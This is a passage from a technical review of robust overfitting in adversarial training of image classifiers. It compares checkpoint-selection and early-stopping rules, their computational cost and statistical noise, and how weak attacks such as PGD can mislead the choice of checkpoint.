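Here "best" means the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on a validation set. Without artificial images, clean accuracy fell after that point too, unlike in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Rice and colleagues. Robust accuracy fell slightly more under AutoAttack than under 40-step PGD, so a weakness of PGD cannot explain the drop. Doubling the run from 400 to 800 epochs barely moved the best epoch, even though the learning rate presumably fell more slowly in the longer run. In this setting, the number of passes through the data seems to have mattered more than the timing of the learning-rate schedule.

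With 20 million artificial images, the best checkpoint came near the end of every run. Longer runs produced better networks, but the gains shrank quickly. Going from 400 to 800 epochs added 1.8 points of robust accuracy, while going from 1,600 to 2,400 added 0.2.

A second set of runs, all lasting 400 epochs, shows how many extra images it takes. Artificial images made up 70% of each epoch, so each one appeared less often when there were more of them:

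| Artificial images | Uses of each one in the run | Best epoch | Fall in AutoAttack accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 280 | 171 | 6.9 |
| 100,000 | 140 | 274 | 5.4 |
| 200,000 | 70 | 365 | 0.8 |
| 500,000 | 28 | 395 | none |
| 1 million | 14 | 394 | none |

The best epoch moved later and the fall shrank as the network trained on each artificial image fewer times, which is what the memorisation explanation predicts. Repeating the original images was not enough on its own to cause a fall, since the network trained on each of them about 120 times in all five runs. In the 2,400-epoch run, where originals made up a fifth of the data, it trained on each one about 480 times without a fall. Perhaps the artificial images kept the network from fitting the originals too closely. Wang and colleagues found that training accuracy decreased as they added more artificial data.

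Image quality also matters. Training with a million images generated in five diffusion steps gave an AutoAttack accuracy of 57.8%. Using 20 steps, which made the images much more realistic, raised it to 63.4%.

### Learning from a robust teacher

Distillation can also extend the useful length of training. In *AdvFunMatch*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 student to match a larger robust teacher on both clean and altered images. Their attack searches within the budget for the image on which the student's and teacher's outputs differ most, rather than for one the student misclassifies. The teacher's output on that image is the training target, so the target changes with the image. The student never uses the original labels.

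On CIFAR-10, training for 1,000 epochs instead of 300 raised the student's AutoAttack accuracy from 56.7% to 58.3% and its clean accuracy from 88.8% to 89.1%. On CIFAR-100, the longer run raised robust accuracy from 30.7% to 32.4% and clean accuracy from 66.7% to 67.6%. Wu and colleagues saw no robust overfitting in the training curves.

Distillation may not account for all of the improvement. The teacher on CIFAR-10 was the wide ResNet that Wang and colleagues had trained for 2,400 epochs with 20 million artificial images, so the student benefited indirectly from that data. The runs also used strong image augmentation, including cutting a patch from one training image and pasting it into another. Rice and colleagues had found such techniques ineffective against robust overfitting with hard labels, but Wu and colleagues found augmentation much more helpful with the teacher's soft labels.

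A robust teacher doesn't always prevent overfitting. In Lee and Chung's later experiments with two strong teachers, the student of one kept its robustness and the student of the other overfitted badly. They suggest that a more capable teacher may be confident about images that the student cannot learn robustly, which brings back the pressure to memorise. The teacher's uncertainty on those images was a strong indicator of how robust the student became. A 1,000-epoch run may therefore work well with one teacher but require early stopping with another.

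### A different optimiser

Most adversarial training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), an optimiser that makes larger changes along directions where the recent gradient is larger. Muon, a newer optimiser, makes changes of roughly equal size along these directions. For each weight matrix, it takes the accumulated gradient $M=P\Sigma V^\top$, where the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the strength of each direction, and uses approximately $PV^\top$ as the update. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares Muon with SGD and with AdamW, which scales the update for each weight separately.

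They trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs without extra data. In one set of runs, the training attack was $\ell_\infty$ with a budget of $8/255$. In the other, it alternated between $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ attacks, and robust accuracy counted only images that withstood $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks:

| Training attack | Optimiser | Robust accuracy, best to last | Clean accuracy, best to last |
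|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | SGD | 45.8% to 41.7% | 78.6% to 82.4% |
| | AdamW | 39.6% to 38.6% | 65.2% to 69.2% |
| | Muon | 43.9% to 43.7% | 78.0% to 85.7% |
| $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ | SGD | 40.4% to 35.1% | 79.2% to 81.2% |
| | AdamW | 36.5% to 32.4% | 66.3% to 70.0% |
| | Muon | 39.3% to 37.8% | 77.5% to 84.8% |

Robust overfitting persists with Muon, most visibly when training combines two attacks, but it is much weaker than with SGD. In the $\ell_\infty$ runs with Muon, robust accuracy fell by 0.2 points after the most robust checkpoint, too little to mean much, while clean accuracy rose by almost eight points. Early stopping would therefore be a poor choice for that network. With SGD, stopping early still produced the most robust network in the comparison. The choice between it and the Muon network depends on whether two more points of robust accuracy are worth seven fewer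 points of clean accuracy.

It is unclear why Muon loses less robustness. Yan and colleagues prove that, with weight decay $\lambda$, the spectral norm of each layer's weights (the largest factor by which they can stretch an input) stays below about $1/\lambda$ if it starts below that limit. With their setting of $\lambda=0.0005$, the limit is 2,000 per layer, which allows two layers together to stretch a perturbation by a factor of four million. This limit is too loose to explain the difference, and they acknowledge that it is a structural property and not a tight guarantee of robustness. Muon's advantage may also not extend to larger problems, since SGD still performed better on ImageNet.

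### How long leading models train

As researchers added more data, the best robust models trained for longer. Wang and colleagues list the following results on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at $8/255$, from wide ResNets that ranked highly on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, between 2020 and 2023:

| Year | Artificial images | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | none | 200 | 85.3% | 57.1% |
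| 2021 | 1 million | 800 | 88.5% | 64.2% |
| 2021 | 100 million | 2,000 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 2023 | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.3% | 70.7% |

All four networks have the same depth and width, so size does not explain the improvement. But the training methods differed in other ways, including the quality of the artificial images.

These runs differ much less in weight updates than in epochs, because the longer runs used larger batches. Rice and colleagues used batches of 128 images, so their 200 epochs took about 78,000 updates. The 2023 model used batches of 1,024, so its 2,000 epochs took about 98,000. The smaller network that Wang and colleagues trained for 2,400 epochs used batches of 2,048 and received about 59,000 updates, fewer than the 200-epoch run, even though it processed twelve times as many images.

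## Stopping rules that measure robustness, and how they performed

The most robust epoch depends on the training data, the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser, so nobody can know it in advance for a new run. Clean accuracy is a poor guide because it often keeps rising while robust accuracy falls. The alternative is to attack the network during training and use the results to choose a checkpoint. Researchers have used or proposed four such rules, and the evidence is strongest for the simplest.

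### Keeping the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy

Rice and colleagues recommend choosing by robust accuracy on held-out images:

1. Before training, set aside some of the labelled images and never train on them.
2. After every epoch, run a fresh PGD attack on these images.
3. Save the weights whenever the share of images still classified correctly reaches a new high.
4. At the end, take the last saved checkpoint and measure its robust accuracy on separate test images.

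To test the rule, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and adversarially trained a small ResNet on the rest. The checkpoint they chose had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint of the run, which they could identify only from the test results. The validation curve also followed the test curve closely throughout the run. These results come from one network and one dataset.

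*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared the settings of 21 earlier adversarial training methods. Training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs, and only two of the methods stopped early. Pang and colleagues made early stopping their default, reporting the checkpoint with the best accuracy under ten-step PGD.

Researchers still use this rule. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025) chose checkpoints in *Does simple trump complex?* with a 20-step PGD attack on 1,024 validation images. Yan and colleagues (2026) used a small validation subset in their comparison of optimisers.

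The procedure above lets the run finish and then goes back to an earlier checkpoint. Ending the run as soon as robust accuracy stops improving would save computing time, but it is riskier. In the main CIFAR-10 run of Rice and colleagues, the lowest robust error came just after the first learning-rate cut, at epoch 100. A program that stopped training at a plateau before the cut would have missed it. Even in linear regression, the adversarial risk can rise slightly and then dip again.

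### What the measurement costs

One step of PGD on an image takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much computation as training on that image once. Checking robustness with ten steps on 1,000 held-out images therefore takes about as much computation as training on 10,000 images. A standard epoch trains on the other 49,000, so running the check every epoch adds about a fifth to the computation, and running it every fifth epoch adds about 4%. Adversarial training with a ten-step attack already takes 11 forward-backward passes per image, or 539,000 per epoch, so checking every epoch adds only about 2%.

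AutoAttack takes far more computation. Its Square Attack alone makes 5,000 queries for every image it fails to break, so if 470 of the 1,000 images withstand it, it makes 2.35 million forward passes on those images. A forward pass takes roughly a third as much computation as a full training pass, so Square Attack takes about as much as one and a half epochs of adversarial training. Running AutoAttack after every epoch would more than double the length of the run, but it is practical to run it once at the end on the few checkpoints with the best PGD accuracy.

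Held-out images also can't be used for training. Rice and colleagues held out 2% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Brooks and colleagues held out 10% but attacked only about a fifth of those images.

### How far chance can shift the choice

If a network's true robust accuracy is $p$, the standard error of an estimate from $n$ images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

At a robust accuracy of 53%, this is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 images and 0.5 points for 10,000.

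A comparison between two checkpoints is more precise than these figures suggest, because both are tested on the same images. Suppose the attack succeeds against only one of the two checkpoints on 100 of the 1,000 images, and the results match on the rest. The standard error of the difference is then about $\sqrt{100}/1000$, or 1 point. With a separate sample for each checkpoint, it would be 2.2 points. An eight-point fall, as in the main run of Rice and colleagues, is therefore too large to be chance, but a half-point difference may be chance.

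Picking the checkpoint with the highest of many noisy scores also makes it look more robust than it is. Suppose 100 checkpoints are equally robust and each score has an independent random error of 0.7 points, which matches the standard error of 1 point for a difference between two scores. The highest score will on average be about 1.8 points too high. With ten checkpoints, it will be about 1.1 points too high. The choice does no harm here because the checkpoints are equally good, but the winning score is a biased estimate of robust accuracy.

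Testing the chosen checkpoint on images that weren't used to select it removes this bias. Yan and colleagues evaluated their final networks on the full test set but warn that their procedure may still introduce checkpoint-selection bias. That would happen if the validation subset was part of the test set.

### Detecting a collapse in single-step adversarial training

Some researchers train with a single-step attack to save time. The fast gradient sign method needs two passes per image, one for the attack and one for the update, compared with 11 for ten-step PGD. This risks catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to withstand the single-step attack but loses its robustness to PGD. The training results don't reveal this loss because they include only the single-step attack.

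This can happen if the correct class loses its lead partway along the straight line from an image to the point that the single-step attack reaches. For example, it might lead by 2 at the image, trail by 1 halfway along the line and lead by 2 again at the end. The single-step attack jumps over this dip and fails, but PGD takes smaller steps, lands in the dip and succeeds. Training penalises errors only at the end of the line, so it may never remove the dip.

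Rice and colleagues credit the usual check to Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), whose paper *Fast is better than free* revived single-step training:

1. At regular intervals, take one batch of training images.
2. Attack it with PGD.
3. If accuracy has collapsed since the last check, end the run and go back to the checkpoint before the collapse.

One batch is enough to detect the drop in robust accuracy because the drop is so large. With 128 images and a robust accuracy of 40%, the standard error is 4.3 points, so a fall to almost zero is about nine standard errors. Ten-step PGD on the batch takes about 1.3% of the compute of a single-step epoch, so the check can be run several times per epoch.

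This check cannot detect robust overfitting, because it uses training images. Rice and colleagues saw both catastrophic and robust overfitting when they trained with the single-step attack for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10. With the recommended attack step of $10/255$, catastrophic overfitting eventually occurred. With a step of $7/255$ it did not, but robust test error still rose from 53.7% at the best epoch to 59.8% at the end. Clean error fell from 13.6% to 12.4% over the same period, so neither the collapse check nor clean accuracy would have revealed the robust overfitting. PGD on held-out images would detect both problems, but it requires more computation.

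### Validating on several attacks

Robust accuracy can rise under one attack while falling under another, even when perturbations are measured in the $\ell_2$ norm for both. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness* (Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret et al., 2022) shows this for the PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks during part of a ResNet-18's training on CIFAR-10 with $\ell_2$ PGD.

Their rule is to run every attack used in training on the validation images, count an image as correct only if all the attacks fail on it, and keep the epoch with the highest count. In one set of experiments, the attacks were $\ell_\infty$ PGD, $\ell_\infty$ DeepFool and $\ell_2$ Carlini–Wagner, and the network also had to classify the unaltered image correctly.

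The results of Yan and colleagues show why the choice of attack matters. They selected checkpoints by $\ell_\infty$ robustness alone, and then measured robustness in other norms as well. These are their results for a small ResNet trained with the Muon optimiser:

| Training attack | Test attack | Selected checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_\infty$ | 43.9% | 43.7% |
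| | $\ell_2$ | 58.6% | 60.8% |
| | $\ell_1$ | 10.2% | 6.0% |
| $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ | $\ell_\infty$ | 39.7% | 38.6% |
| | $\ell_2$ | 63.1% | 67.2% |
| | $\ell_1$ | 51.0% | 50.9% |

In both runs, the last checkpoint was the better choice for robustness to $\ell_2$ attacks. In the first run, however, keeping it would have reduced the network's robustness to $\ell_1$ attacks by two fifths.

Counting only the images that withstand every attack is stricter than averaging the accuracies, and the difference can be important. Ibrahim and colleagues trained two fully connected networks on MNIST with the same three attacks. One minimised the average loss over the attacks and the unaltered images. The other also had a penalty on the variance of these losses, which pushes the network towards equal performance on all of them. The first row below is the mean of the four accuracies they report:

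| Measure | Average loss | With variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy over the four training conditions | 82.1% | 78.3% |
| Correct under all four | 63.2% | 63.4% |
| Correct under all of a set of new attacks | 3.4% | 34.6% |

The new attacks were AutoAttack and harder versions of DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. The network that almost always fails against them has the better average over the familiar attacks, and the two networks tie on the stricter count. The networks come from two training methods rather than two epochs of one run, but a checkpoint rule could go wrong in the same way. Keeping one strong attack out of training and using it only for validation would give some protection.

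The main experiments used this rule for every training method, so they do not measure how much the rule itself contributed. The right time to stop also varied. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, Ibrahim and colleagues had to stop much earlier than on MNIST, and accuracy under attack no longer changed steadily in one direction.

### Choosing a peak near the clean-accuracy plateau

For graph neural networks, Ennadir and colleagues recommend stopping at the peak of accuracy under attack, when clean accuracy is already close to its final level, but they did not test this as a rule. It also needs a definition of "close". One way to make it precise is to choose a tolerance $\tau$:

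1. Record clean accuracy and accuracy under attack on held-out data after every epoch.
2. Find the highest clean accuracy of the run.
3. Discard every epoch whose clean accuracy is more than $\tau$ below it.
4. Of the remaining epochs, keep the one with the highest accuracy under attack.

The tolerance is how much clean accuracy one is willing to give up for robustness. Setting it to zero amounts to choosing the checkpoint by clean accuracy, while setting it very high is the same as keeping the best PGD checkpoint.

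In Yan and colleagues' $\ell_\infty$ runs, a tolerance of 2 points would rule out the most robust checkpoint with both Muon and SGD. This would reduce robustness very little with Muon, but could reduce it substantially with SGD.

### Four rules applied to one invented run

The rules can lead to different checkpoints even when everyone has the same measurements. The figures below are invented. They describe a network trained with a single-step attack that suffers catastrophic overfitting shortly before the end:

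| Epoch | Clean accuracy | PGD, held-out images | PGD and a second attack, held-out images | PGD, one training batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 78% | 44% | 42% | 46% |
| 40 | 82% | 47% | 40% | 52% |
| 60 | 85% | 46% | 38% | 58% |
| 80 | 86% | 43% | 35% | 63% |
| 100 | 87% | 1% | 0% | 2% |

- Keeping the best PGD accuracy on held-out images gives epoch 40.
- Going back to the last checkpoint before the collapse gives epoch 80.
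- Requiring each image to withstand both attacks gives epoch 20.
- Taking the best PGD accuracy within 2 points of the highest clean accuracy gives epoch 60.

Choosing by clean accuracy would give epoch 100, when the network has no robustness left.

The collapse check leads to the least robust of the four checkpoints because it only guards against a sudden failure. PGD accuracy is only 1 point higher at epoch 40 than at epoch 60, or ten images out of 1,000, so another sample of images could reverse the preference for epoch 40. The widening gap between the two held-out attack columns suggests that PGD accuracy becomes a less reliable measure of robustness as training continues. At epoch 20, the second attack succeeds on only 2% of images where PGD fails, but at epoch 60 it does so on 8%. PGD accuracy therefore rises between epochs 20 and 40 while robustness to the two attacks together falls.

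### Signals that need no held-out images

A small validation set gives noisy estimates, and a large one leaves fewer images for training. Mahsereci, Lassner and colleagues (2017), in *Early Stopping without a Validation Set*, avoid this trade-off by using the gradients that are already computed during training. They propose stopping when the gradient is so small that it could be due to the chance selection of training examples.

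Let $g_k$ be the gradient for weight $k$, averaged over a batch of $m$ examples, and let $\hat\Sigma_k$ be the variance of that gradient between examples. For a network with $D$ weights, the rule is to stop when

$$1-\frac{m}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D}\frac{g_k^2}{\hat\Sigma_k}>0 .$$

If the true gradient were zero, $g_k^2$ would on average equal $\hat\Sigma_k/m$, so each term $m\,g_k^2/\hat\Sigma_k$ would be about 1. Training stops when the average of these terms over all weights falls below 1. For example, with 100 examples and a standard deviation of 0.5 between them, the batch average would typically be about 0.05 in size by chance alone. A measured gradient of 0.15 then gives a term of 9, while a gradient of 0.03 gives 0.36. Computing the variances means each backward pass takes about 1.25 times as much computation.

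Mahsereci and colleagues tested the rule on ordinary prediction tasks, including tumour classification and MNIST, but not on accuracy under attack. The rule also may not find the most robust epoch, because it detects when the training data can no longer improve clean predictions, and a network can lose robustness long before then.

The linear regression of Scetbon and Dohmatob gives an extreme example. Suppose the features are uncorrelated, the labels have no noise, and we compute the gradient on a large number $M$ of examples. Let $p_j$ be the share of the remaining clean error that comes from feature $j$. The gradient and its variation between examples then shrink together, and each term in the sum stays close to $p_j/(1+p_j)$. The shares add up to 1, so the terms add up to at least $\tfrac12$, and the average that has to fall below 1 is at least $M/(2D)$. With many more examples than features,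 the rule never stops training, although the best stopping time for robustness may be early.

One could instead compute the same statistic from the gradients of adversarial training. It would then at least be based on the right loss, but Mahsereci and colleagues did not test this.

Another possible signal is local complexity, the number of bends in a network's output near an image, which can be measured without labels. Humayun and colleagues observed a late fall in local complexity before robustness rose, so such a fall might be a reason to keep training. But they reported it as a pattern in training curves, not as a stopping rule, and the pattern does not show how far local complexity must fall.

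### A weak attack can select the wrong network

Every rule that relies on PGD assumes that PGD finds most of the adversarial examples. Brooks and colleagues show how badly this can fail. They trained a VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with several methods designed to enlarge the input margin. They then tested the networks at a budget of $8/255$ with APGD-CE, the part of AutoAttack that follows the cross-entropy loss, and with the full AutoAttack:

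| Training method | Clean accuracy | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 89.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Margin loss based on Elsayed and colleagues | 87.4% | 14.3% | 0% |
| The same after a period of standard training, with an exponential penalty on small margins | 83.6% | 49.3% | 0.1% |
| DyART | 72.8% | 33.5% | 33.2% |

DyART is a more elaborate method that calculates more accurately how a change in the weights moves the boundary. The third network scores higher than DyART on both clean accuracy and APGD-CE, so anyone choosing by APGD-CE would have picked a network with almost no robustness.

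Large logits are a plausible cause. The simpler margin loss estimates the margin as the logit gap divided by the gradient norm, but treats the gradient norm as a constant when the weights are updated. Training can therefore raise the estimate by increasing the gap without making the network less sensitive to its input. A large gap can stall APGD-CE, but not the attacks in AutoAttack that use other losses. Brooks and colleagues suspect that DyART did better because its margin gradients are more accurate, which is consistent with this explanation.

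Smaller errors are harder to notice. Pang and colleagues tested a way of speeding up adversarial training in which the attack on each training image ends soon after it has changed the predicted label. Across three schedules for how many extra steps to allow, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by only 0.4 to 0.9 points, a drop that could easily go unnoticed on a validation set of 1,000 images. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 1.9 to 2.6 points, while clean accuracy rose by three to four points. Someone relying on PGD would have thought that clean accuracy had improved with almost no loss of robustness.

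### When no checkpoint is good enough

Early stopping can only select from the networks that a training run produces. Pang and colleagues found that a slightly different weight decay could lower robust accuracy by more than 7%, even when they compared adversarially trained networks at their best PGD checkpoints. With less weight decay, the networks learned faster but were more prone to robust overfitting. Cutting the learning rate before the overfitting began did not make up for the difference.

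Early stopping also can't always make up for the wrong training method. In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) studied attacks that directly weaken the information about the class, such as darkening an object or covering part of it. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, consists of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds, and the task is to tell water birds from land birds. The attacker may brighten or darken the bird by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Clarysse and colleagues tried 65 brightness levels on every test image, so a weak search is unlikely to have distorted their results.

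One study trained a ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, on only 20 images. Adversarial training gave a higher robust error than standard training. Stopping each run at the epoch with the lowest robust error on held-out images narrowed the gap but did not close it. The average robust error was then 33.5% for adversarial training and 29.1% for standard training. With more than about 200 training images, adversarial training did better.

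Clarysse and colleagues explain the effect with a linear classifier. In one of their settings, a single feature determines the class and has the value $+6$ or $-6$. Another 999 features are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1. There are 50 training examples, and the attacker can shift the informative feature by up to 4. With so few examples, the classifier can also separate the classes using the noise. In the limit of long training, the ratio between its weight on the informative feature and the length of its weights on the noise is about

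$$\frac{6-\epsilon_{\text{train}}}{\sqrt{999/50}} ,$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{train}}$ is the budget of the training attack. Standard training gives a ratio of 1.34. Adversarial training with a budget of 4 gives only 0.45, because the attack has removed most of the useful signal from the training examples. Under attack at test time, the first classifier has an error of about 0.4% and the second about 19%.

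Stopping early would hardly help in this model. The weights start at zero, and after the first few steps they point roughly towards the average of the training examples, with negative-class examples multiplied by −1. That average already has about the same signal-to-noise ratio as the final classifier.

The rule is also hard to use with so little data. At a robust error of 30%, an estimate from 20 held-out images has a standard error of 10 points, far more than the difference between the two methods. A useful validation set would have to be much larger than the training set, and adding those images to the training set might improve robustness more than any choice of epoch.

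With standard training on larger datasets, the checkpoints of a run may all score zero, in which case the rule cannot rank them. The standard VGG-16 of Brooks and colleagues, for example, had 0% robust accuracy at a budget of $8/255$. Lowering the budget until the scores differ allows a choice, but the checkpoint that is best against very small perturbations may not be best against larger ones. Even the best checkpoint may have little robustness, as in the fine-tuning runs on Caltech-256.
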